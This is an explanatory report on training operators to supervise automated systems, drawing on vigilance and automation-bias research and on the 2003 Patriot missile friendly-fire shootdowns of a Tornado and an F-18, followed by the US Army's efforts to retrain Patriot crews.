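# Training human operators to supervise automated systems

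## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

In many workplaces a machine now does the work and a person watches it. An autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilots monitor their instruments. Software keeps a chemical plant at the right temperature and pressure while someone in the control room watches the readings. Some air-defence systems can identify an incoming missile and fire at it without human action. Engineers call the person on duty the operator. Operators have little to do for most of a shift, but a great deal when the machine fails or a situation arises that its designers did not foresee. Employers have to train them for those rare moments. Since the Second World War, when radar crews began to miss enemy submarines on their screens, psychologists have studied why people handle such moments badly.

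### Four ways to share control

A lift with an attendant shows how a person and a machine can divide a job. Under manual control, the attendant pulls the doors shut by hand. If the lift has a motor and an approval button, the attendant is "in the loop" because the doors cannot close until the attendant presses the button. Under supervisory control, also called being "on the loop", the doors close on a timer while the attendant watches for late passengers and presses "door open" if one appears. A fully autonomous lift has no attendant and no button, so nobody can stop the doors.

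Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give the attendant at the "door open" button as the simplest case of supervisory control. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, places control arrangements on a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. For the operator, the important difference between them is what happens if he or she does nothing. When the attendant is in the loop, the system waits for a command, so inattention keeps the passengers waiting. When the attendant is on the loop, the system acts unless he or she intervenes, so inattention can let the doors close on someone.

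The concept of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), he started from a problem in spaceflight. Signals between the ground and a distant craft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between people on the ground and computers on board. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

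Sheridan also drew up a ten-step scale of automation. At step 1 the computer gives no help, and at step 10 it acts without regard to the operator. The boundary between being in the loop and being on it falls between steps 5 and 6. At step 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the operator approves. At step 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

He described the operator's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Learning is the weakest step, because an operator who rarely intervenes has little experience to learn from.

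### From watching to acting

To monitor and intervene, the operator has to watch the process, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide whether to overrule the machine, and act in time.

Watching an automated system takes vigilance, or sustained attention to a task in which almost nothing happens. British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more radar blips as a watch went on, despite long training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his test, observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step a second and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. It jumped 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detection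 fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found that at least half of the total loss occurred within the first 15 minutes.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited this work for the much stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. In Mackworth's figures, performance declines but does not collapse, and some later experiments with complicated displays found hardly any decline over several hours, though the observers still missed signals. But Mackworth's observers had a signal about every 100 seconds, while the operator of a reliable machine may wait years for one. According to the same review chapter, people detect signals less accurately the rarer they are.

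Researchers still dispute why performance falls. Klein and Feltmate (2025) weigh three explanations in *The vigilance decrement*: observers become worse at telling a signal from the background, they become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or they stop attending to the display for a while. The reluctance may be reasonable, since people who see few signals learn to expect few. There is less doubt about what helps. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance, and a telephone call or feedback on results restored it at least partly. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

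Noticing a fault also depends on where the operator is looking. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people overseeing automation of constant reliability with people overseeing automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant version were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this complacency, which in this field means checking a system less often than its real reliability justifies. When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently. This is somewhat at odds with Mackworth's findings, since some of his observers' performance declined even though they had nothing else to do. Still, it suggests that an employer who gives the monitor other duties should expect more missed failures.

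Some faults are hidden from any operator until late. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hold a reading steady by compensating for a growing fault, so the trend shows only when the controller can no longer compensate.

Once operators notice something, they need situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People who run a process by hand build this up as they work. People who have only been watching detect trouble later and respond less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge illustrated it with manual plant operators, who might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer at once gets none of that time, and some failures leave only seconds to respond. Her figure comes from working practice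 rather than an experiment, but it suggests that rebuilding situation awareness can take minutes.

The supervisor must then decide whether to believe the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to report, despite contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, when a person does nothing because no alert came, from errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. One of their examples is the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. Nobody had to decide within seconds, so time pressure cannot fully explain this kind of error.

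Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer even though they could have seen that they did it better and faster themselves. Bainbridge reports another study in which a computer aid made results worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. In both cases, people acted on how much they believed in the machine, regardless of its actual merits.

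Last, the operator has to act, which skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, makes harder. Experienced plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argued that timing and the sense of how large an adjustment to make are among the first refinements operators lose, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. She did not estimate how fast this happens, and the rate surely differs between skills.

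### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who was writing mainly about process plants, traced these troubles to the way designers automate. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has removed the everyday practice that would have made them skilled, and rusty operators have the added work of correcting their own mistakes.

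She found a similar contradiction in monitoring. A company installs a computer because the computer can consider more factors and decide faster than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Nobody can check them in real time. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis if the company had already found human judgement inadequate.

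Operators get little experience of rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of running and an operator works 1,500 hours a year. The operator will meet the fault about once in seven years on average. If faults occur at random, someone who stays in the post for three years has nearly a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. With a machine ten times more reliable, the average interval would be about 67 years, longer than a working life. Experience on the job cannot teach operators how to respond to such a fault, and each uneventful shift teaches them to expect the machine to be fine.

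If the plant runs day and night, the fault occurs about every 14 months, but a given operator is on duty for only one occurrence in six. The organisation can therefore build up experience that no single operator has, if it records what happened and trains the other operators on it.

Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators get little practice at handling faults when a system rarely fails. She also suspected that the plants of her time were relying on skills their operators had gained from running them by hand. Later recruits would never get that experience.

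### What training can and cannot change

An operator who intervenes has to understand the process and how the automation works, including the conditions in which it tends to fail. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching was enough, because people forget knowledge they never use and barely understand it if they have never tried applying it.

Operators need a simulator or the real controls to practise their responses. Bainbridge preferred to let them run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and she recommended simulators where managers would not take that idea seriously. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Practice may also help with vigilance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better when signals later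 became rare, and an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made detection automatic and removed the decline in vigilance. These results are no more than encouraging, because they come from laboratory tasks with simple signals.

Training can also shape operators' trust in a system, with the aim of matching that trust to the system's actual record rather than simply raising it. Hawley and colleagues relay advice to teach operators how reliable to expect the system to be, what causes its errors and which situations trigger them. Some experimenters go further and let trainees experience the failures.

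Bainbridge saw that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Trainers can rehearse known emergencies, but for unknown ones they can only teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, so the operator has to fill in what they leave out. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole human factors profession, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability even though its training and procedures would fail without that variation.

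Other parts of the problem depend on design and management rather than training. Designers decide whether an alarm draws attention to a fault, whether the displays make sense to someone who has not been following events, and whether the automation fails visibly. Managers set the length of a watch, the breaks, the operator's other duties and how long people stay in the job. Mackworth found that rest worked and exhortation did not. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, came to doubt that training could solve the problem. He calls reliable supervisory control of a complex system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such a job.

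Time is the hardest constraint. If a process can keep running safely for several minutes, an operator can think and then shut it down by hand. If there is less time, well-practised manual responses may give the operator a little more. Bainbridge saw no useful role for the operator in failures that develop within a few seconds. These need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

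## Patriot crews and the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

Patriot, the system Hawley worked on, is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. The computer displays every object the radar follows as a track, a symbol labelled with an identity such as friendly, unknown or hostile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

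During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, which the units shot down by mistake, killing the three people aboard.

### An automatic mode from a nuclear-war system

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and has to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", and the system fires unless he or she stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

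An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer ran the battle. Hawley thought this reasonable for Safeguard, because people fighting a nuclear war would accept a very high risk of error.

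Patriot's targets fly lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, so its computer has far more chances to confuse one object with another. Hawley took part in studies of the system before the Army fielded it in 1984. They suggested that the automatic logic was too brittle for use against aircraft, meaning that it tended to fail in situations its designers had not foreseen. A person might be able to make sense of an ambiguous track, but the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement. The Army at first instructed units not to use the automatic mode.

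The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War newly convinced that Patriot's automatic mode worked. Crews had switched to it against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement. The evidence that it worked was poor. The celebrated first interception was a false alarm, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day*. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance, told CBS News in *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four interceptions out of 44. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

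### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew would therefore fire at a friendly aircraft only if they mistook it for a missile.

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises an RAF inquiry that had access to the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. At 2.48 a.m. local time, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, and the pilot had just begun to descend. A symbol on a Patriot battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery's crew. They sent an IFF query, a radio signal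 that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Their missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

Each clue had misled the crew for a different reason. The symbol appeared because the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. Investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not respond because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the flight.

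The battery's own IFF could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, and a complete loss of power would have prevented that.

Accounts of how long the crew had differ widely. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the false classification to the aircraft's destruction, which is compatible with the Ministry's figure because it includes the missile's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) mentions less than 10 seconds in passing. The one-minute figure seems the best supported, since the RAF's investigators had the recorder and the witnesses.

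The crew had a minute to act and could have used it to wait. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could also have asked someone else, but this was difficult because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to the wider air picture, which might have let them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF set was not working.

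### The F-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 25 March, a US Air Force F-16 pilot found that a radar was targeting him and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

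Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and his flight leader were returning to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. Nobody can reconstruct the next moments exactly, because none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working. The order of events comes mainly from two accounts. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a summary by US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is by a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion and later spoke to Army sources.

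One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told battalion headquarters, where the staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front, evidently Echo Battery, reached the same conclusion. Echo's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Intelligence officers had warned the battalion to expect chemical warheads in this area. Echo's crew had seen many false tracks in the preceding weeks, but this one looked much more credible. According to Central Command, the matching reports made both batteries and headquarters increasingly confident that the track was a missile.

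They had less reason for confidence than they thought. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory. If that happened here, the second battery's report came from the same fault and did not confirm the track.

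The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at headquarters, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and only the launchers' standby status prevented them from firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as the launchers were ready, the system fired two missiles. They were a newer type that uses its own seeker to steer into the target, and with no ballistic missile present, they homed in on the F-18. White radioed that he could see the missiles and that they were tracking him. Navy officials told his father that it was probably over within four seconds. The screen in the control van showed an enemy missile as destroyed, and the crew were euphoric.

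Echo's operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but according to Riggs the missiles launched before anyone could look. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. On Alpha's screen, the other F-18's label had just changed from unknown track to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources thought that these tracks were friendly aircraft too.

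### Who or what decided to fire

The sources disagree about the engagement mode in both shootdowns. The Ministry of Defence does not name a mode for the Tornado case, but it states that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide, which suggests semi-automatic operation. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but the inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's embrace of the automatic mode. The evidence suggests that a person decided to fire on the Tornado, but it does not establish which mode the crew had selected.

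Accounts conflict on whether the launch at the F-18 was intended. According to the Washington Post, Central Command found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley describes an order to get ready that caused a launch nobody had asked for. Hawley's account of the mechanism is more convincing, because Riggs's Army sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automated launch, and because Hawley's team had read documents from the boards of inquiry. Central Command's summary may have called the order a launch order because a launch followed. Hawley is the only source for the claim that the director did not mean to fire.

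### What the Army had taught its crews

The RAF inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but said its training had focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. The Army's board of inquiry was more critical. Its reports are classified, but Hawley quotes several passages, including the judgement that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews "trained to such a limited standard." This is compatible with the RAF's finding, because the crew could have met a training standard that was too low.

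The board mainly criticised rote drill, which rewards carrying out a fixed procedure and does not test judgement. Units taught the air battle much as they taught soldiers to pack up a battery and set it up again. Evaluators checked whether crews could perform the routines, and crews that passed believed they were ready for combat. In Hawley's view, the aim was to certify people for the duty roster, and success in the drills became the working measure of skill. He argues that this made the crews brittle in the same way as the software.

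Staffing made matters worse. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training, though he gives no figures. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would lower the need for training, but each upgrade made the system more complicated. In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley writes that operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army usually reassigned them sooner.

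The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's van and at battalion headquarters. A junior officer made the first decision in a battery. When Riggs visited Echo Battery before the war, its tactical control officer was a lieutenant, with an enlisted specialist in the next seat. A British press report in the AI Incident Database described the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced.

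Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot misclassified tracks, but these crews did not know this, and operator training and procedures did not cover it. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s, and further friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot unit would have shot down four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan encountered false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. When the false tracks appeared in Kuwait, the contractor's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them for practice.

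In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* said that Patriot soldiers trained extensively in "a highly realistic, joint service environment". That claim is hard to reconcile with the findings of the Army's own board.

### How much trust a missile symbol deserved

Even a very accurate system can produce many false alarms if friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. Suppose that Patriot reports every real missile correctly and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000. It then produces this many false threats:

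41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4

The nine real missiles and about four friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles make about 13 threat reports. Although the system has handled 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly, when an operator sees a missile symbol, there is only about a two-in-three chance that it represents a real missile.

The error rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed misclassification rate | False threats | Share of threat reports that are friendly aircraft |
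|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

The calculation probably makes the system look better than it was. Several batteries could observe the same flight, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a tiny chance of error per sighting could lead to a shootdown. Riggs writes that there were also hundreds of false tracks, with no aircraft behind them.

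The odds were worse still for the crew that shot down the Tornado. None of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged in the war was a real anti-radiation missile. The crew could not have known this on the third day of the war, but their commanders could have told them to expect many friendly aircraft and to check any missile symbol.

### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air-defence school. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He told system developers and training developers so but, in his words, "got nowhere". To focus the discussion, he wrote *The Human Side of Automation*, a paper on what the research implied for air defence. The Army did not act on it. The project ended that year,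 Hawley moved to other work, and the paper remained unpublished until 2005.

In 2004, while the Army Research Laboratory was examining the shootdowns, Hawley gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he met one of the inquiry's technical specialists, who had a copy on his desk and asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992. The specialist said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

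This story comes from Hawley himself, and the published text was written after the shootdowns and discusses them, so readers cannot tell from it exactly what the original predicted. He also says only that his profession can foresee the kinds of error people will make with a system, not when or how often they will make them. Still, the Army did not have to rely on Hawley, because its own tests and exercises had pointed to the same danger for a decade.

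### Where the blame lies

The official investigations were mostly lenient towards the crews. Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", had acted within its rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

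The findings on the F-18 were less consistent. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but their public summary did not specify which ones. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight, but Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the proposed reprimand was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the evidence looked clear only to people who already knew what the target was. He added that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

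The Defense Science Board looked mainly at equipment and organisation. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence units shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

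Ding traces the problem further back, to how the Army buys software. Contractors worked through a fixed sequence of requirements, design and construction, and soldiers tried the result when it was too late to change much. Hawley recalled testing an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, since they would have had very little time or information to overrule the computer.

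If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha Battery overruled the computer, and so did Echo a day after the shootdown. Distance helped Alpha. Echo had no better equipment than the day before and had even lost its link to headquarters, but its commanders now knew that the system could be badly wrong. The Army had known this for years and could have taught it before the war at little cost. The crew that shot down the Tornado might also have used its minute to wait if it had expected false alarms.

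However, a crew that hesitates over every symbol may let a real missile through. Patriot crews also engaged nine real missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Training could not have repaired the Tornado's IFF equipment or delivered the battery's missing radios. Near Karbala, a sceptical crew in the van would have had almost no time to act once the launchers were ready. The tactical director there most needed better training, to know that ordering the launchers to be readied in automatic mode would cause them to fire. Better still, designers could have made the orders to prepare and to fire impossible to confuse.

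## The US Army's effort to retrain Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory why Patriot's operators had trusted the system so completely the year before. He also wanted to know how they could be vigilant when long hours in which nothing happened gave way to what he called "one minute of panic". Boards of inquiry had already examined the details of the two shootdowns. Vane wanted to understand how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable".

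Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' papers, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project, after Vane's complaint about a "lack of vigilance", but the team traced the problem mainly to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. In October it recommended to Vane that the Army change the system and its chain of command so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions, and reconsider how much expertise those soldiers needed. A month later the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations and asked for confusing exercises that included surprises for the crew.

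### The proposed programme

An Army official then asked the team to describe what good training would look like. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed starting with a new analysis of the decisions a crew has to make. The Army usually broke a job into a fixed sequence of tasks, but in an air battle the crew choose each action based on what they see, and several sequences of actions can lead to the same good result.

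The Army's existing analysis of an air battle was a poor basis for retraining Patriot crews. *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012), an outside review for the Pentagon, found that the Army's analysis divided the battle into 10 steps and 109 sub-steps and had not kept up with Patriot's upgrades. One sub-step was to confirm that operators had received training in identification friend or foe (IFF) procedures. An operator who had forgotten the procedures could still meet this requirement.

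Next, crews would learn how the software classifies tracks and when it is likely to be wrong, so that they would know when to check it. The Army would have to test Patriot to its limits to teach this, and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Hawley and colleagues were unsure that even well-prepared operators could judge correctly when to overrule the machine, and they called for experiments.

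Crews would then practise on ordinary battles and later on ambiguous ones. The team wanted instructors to script each scenario around particular decisions and to coach the crew closely, because it had seen units run exercises with little supervision. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, since trainees recognise it and start playing to win the exercise. Crews also needed varied surprises, because if exercises only copied the events of 2003, crews might learn them as one more routine. They had to be allowed to fail and learn from it.

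Automation filters the information on the screen, so a beginner may never see the details from which experts learn to recognise patterns. The team asked whether soldiers should first learn on less automated equipment, but did not settle the question.

After each exercise, an instructor would explain why a decision was right or wrong, and the crew would practise the weak parts again. Tests would cover the whole job as well as its separate tasks. Hawley and colleagues warned that a trainee could pass every task test and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle.

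### How long it takes to become an expert

The last part of the proposal was more time. The team set a minimum of 5,000 hours of practice for an entry-level expert, which it equated with two years of full-time work. At 40 hours a week it would take nearly two and a half. The team found that US Patriot crews qualified much sooner than people in two comparable jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
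| US Patriot officer in the battery's van | About 8 months |
| US enlisted operator in the van | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller handling en route flights | 28–40 months |

The US figures include as little as four months of on-the-job training, and more than half of the enlisted course covered maintenance. In Israel, all the training for these posts dealt with the air battle. Israeli operators also took regular practical exams after qualifying, and anyone who failed one was automatically removed from alert duty.

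The comparison is inexact because the Israeli total includes a general officers' course and time served in junior posts. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that Israel had found the right length, and they offered no evidence that its crews made fewer mistakes. The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, and other researchers say 10,000, depending on what they mean by an expert. Still, the US times were well below all of these standards.

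Longer training would do little good if soldiers then moved to another job. The team's model was Army aviation. Its warrant officers, who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, keep flying throughout their careers, while commissioned pilots eventually move on to staff jobs and command.

Experience alone may not produce better judgement, however. Brooks and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1990s in which 28 two-person Patriot teams fought simulated battles. The researchers varied the number of tracks and how much the clues about each aircraft conflicted. Teams that had worked together for longer did better only on the tasks they routinely practised. They had no advantage with unknown aircraft when some clues suggested a friend and others an enemy. Training in communication did not improve the teams' performance either. These results support the proposal to practise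 ambiguous cases and suggest that the Army would gain little by simply keeping crews together for longer.

Selection matters too. In a RAND study of enlisted Patriot operators, summarised in the same review, a difference of one category on the Army's aptitude test had at least as much effect as a year's experience.

### The software test of 2006

The Army soon had a chance to apply this advice. It had written a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults that appeared in 2003. A unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 to test the upgrade. The test also included a new control centre at battalion headquarters, modelled on those of the Navy's Aegis ships. If the centre worked, firing decisions would move there from the vans.

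*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. The standards were inadequate, the feedback was poor, and the unit spent too little effort on the air battle itself. Hawley writes that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, but he does not say how many there were.

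The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the PDB-6 software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, but the request to release it to units barely addressed the problem. Hawley had seen this before in his review of 20 years of Patriot test reports. Testers had noticed many of the same human errors, but developers dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

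The test could not show how much the software was to blame. A poorly trained crew will make mistakes even with good equipment, so testers cannot easily tell system faults from operator errors. This was one of Hawley's complaints about the test, and it also makes the test weak evidence against PDB-6. The test did not evaluate Hawley's programme either, because the unit had not trained that way.

### What reached the crews

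By 2007 Hawley expected the Army to revise its training, and he called a demonstration of new methods in one unit a tentative first step. Progress after that was slow. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) proposed adding the study of teamwork and expert judgement to the Army's usual task lists. They did the work at the request of the head of the Air Defense School and an Army headquarters office. The school approved a trial on Patriot air battle training in 2014, eight years after the original proposal.

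In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) give the fullest account of what crews were then learning. They interviewed trainers and leaders at the school and in units, and watched two battalions prepare for missions overseas. The battalions' final exercises came closest to what Hawley's team had wanted. A visiting group of specialists ran three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviewed every one with the crews. The specialists added surprises during the battles and sometimes cut communications or made crews wear chemical protective suits.

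Even here, most of the training concerned procedures. Apart from deciding what to do first, crews faced a real decision only about once every two battles. When a crew did badly, trainers reran the same scenario or one very like it, and the crew tended to repeat the procedure without working out a new solution.

Soldiers gave a more favourable account. Of the 20 the researchers surveyed at Fort Bragg, 14 said their training often or always made them analyse information to deal with misclassified tracks. The main lesson of 2003 seems to have reached at least some units. The researchers had not watched this brigade's own training, so they could not tell how well it taught the skill.

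The Army changed less about who sat at the screens. Enlisted operators took a 20-week course, compared with 19 weeks in 2006. New lieutenants had 12 weeks of air defence training, only part of it on Patriot. Patriot warrant officers were the kind of specialists Hawley's team wanted. The Army chose them from experienced sergeants and gave them a 35-week course. Several had previously commanded a van's crew, but the researchers saw only lieutenants in that role. In one crew, a private regularly filled the assistant's seat, normally a sergeant's job. Soldiers ran each battery's training on top of their other duties, often with little preparation, and one of them held the junior enlisted rank of specialist.

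The Army had reasons to value procedure. An inexperienced officer who improvises can cause a disaster, and rules for a particular mission may leave a crew little to decide. Graves and colleagues also argue that if a hesitant crew let through a missile carrying a weapon of mass destruction, it could do far more harm than a friendly-fire incident. This is a good argument for drilling the routine parts of the job thoroughly, which Hawley's team also wanted, but it does not help a crew decide which kind of case they are facing.

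### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues tried to give new operators more practice making decisions. They asked 26 experienced soldiers and instructors which situations called for real thought and identified nine. Some, such as a misclassified track or a friendly aircraft close to an enemy one, resembled the events of 2003. The researchers then built a computer course around a fictional war in the south-eastern United States, using weapons data from public sources to keep it unclassified.

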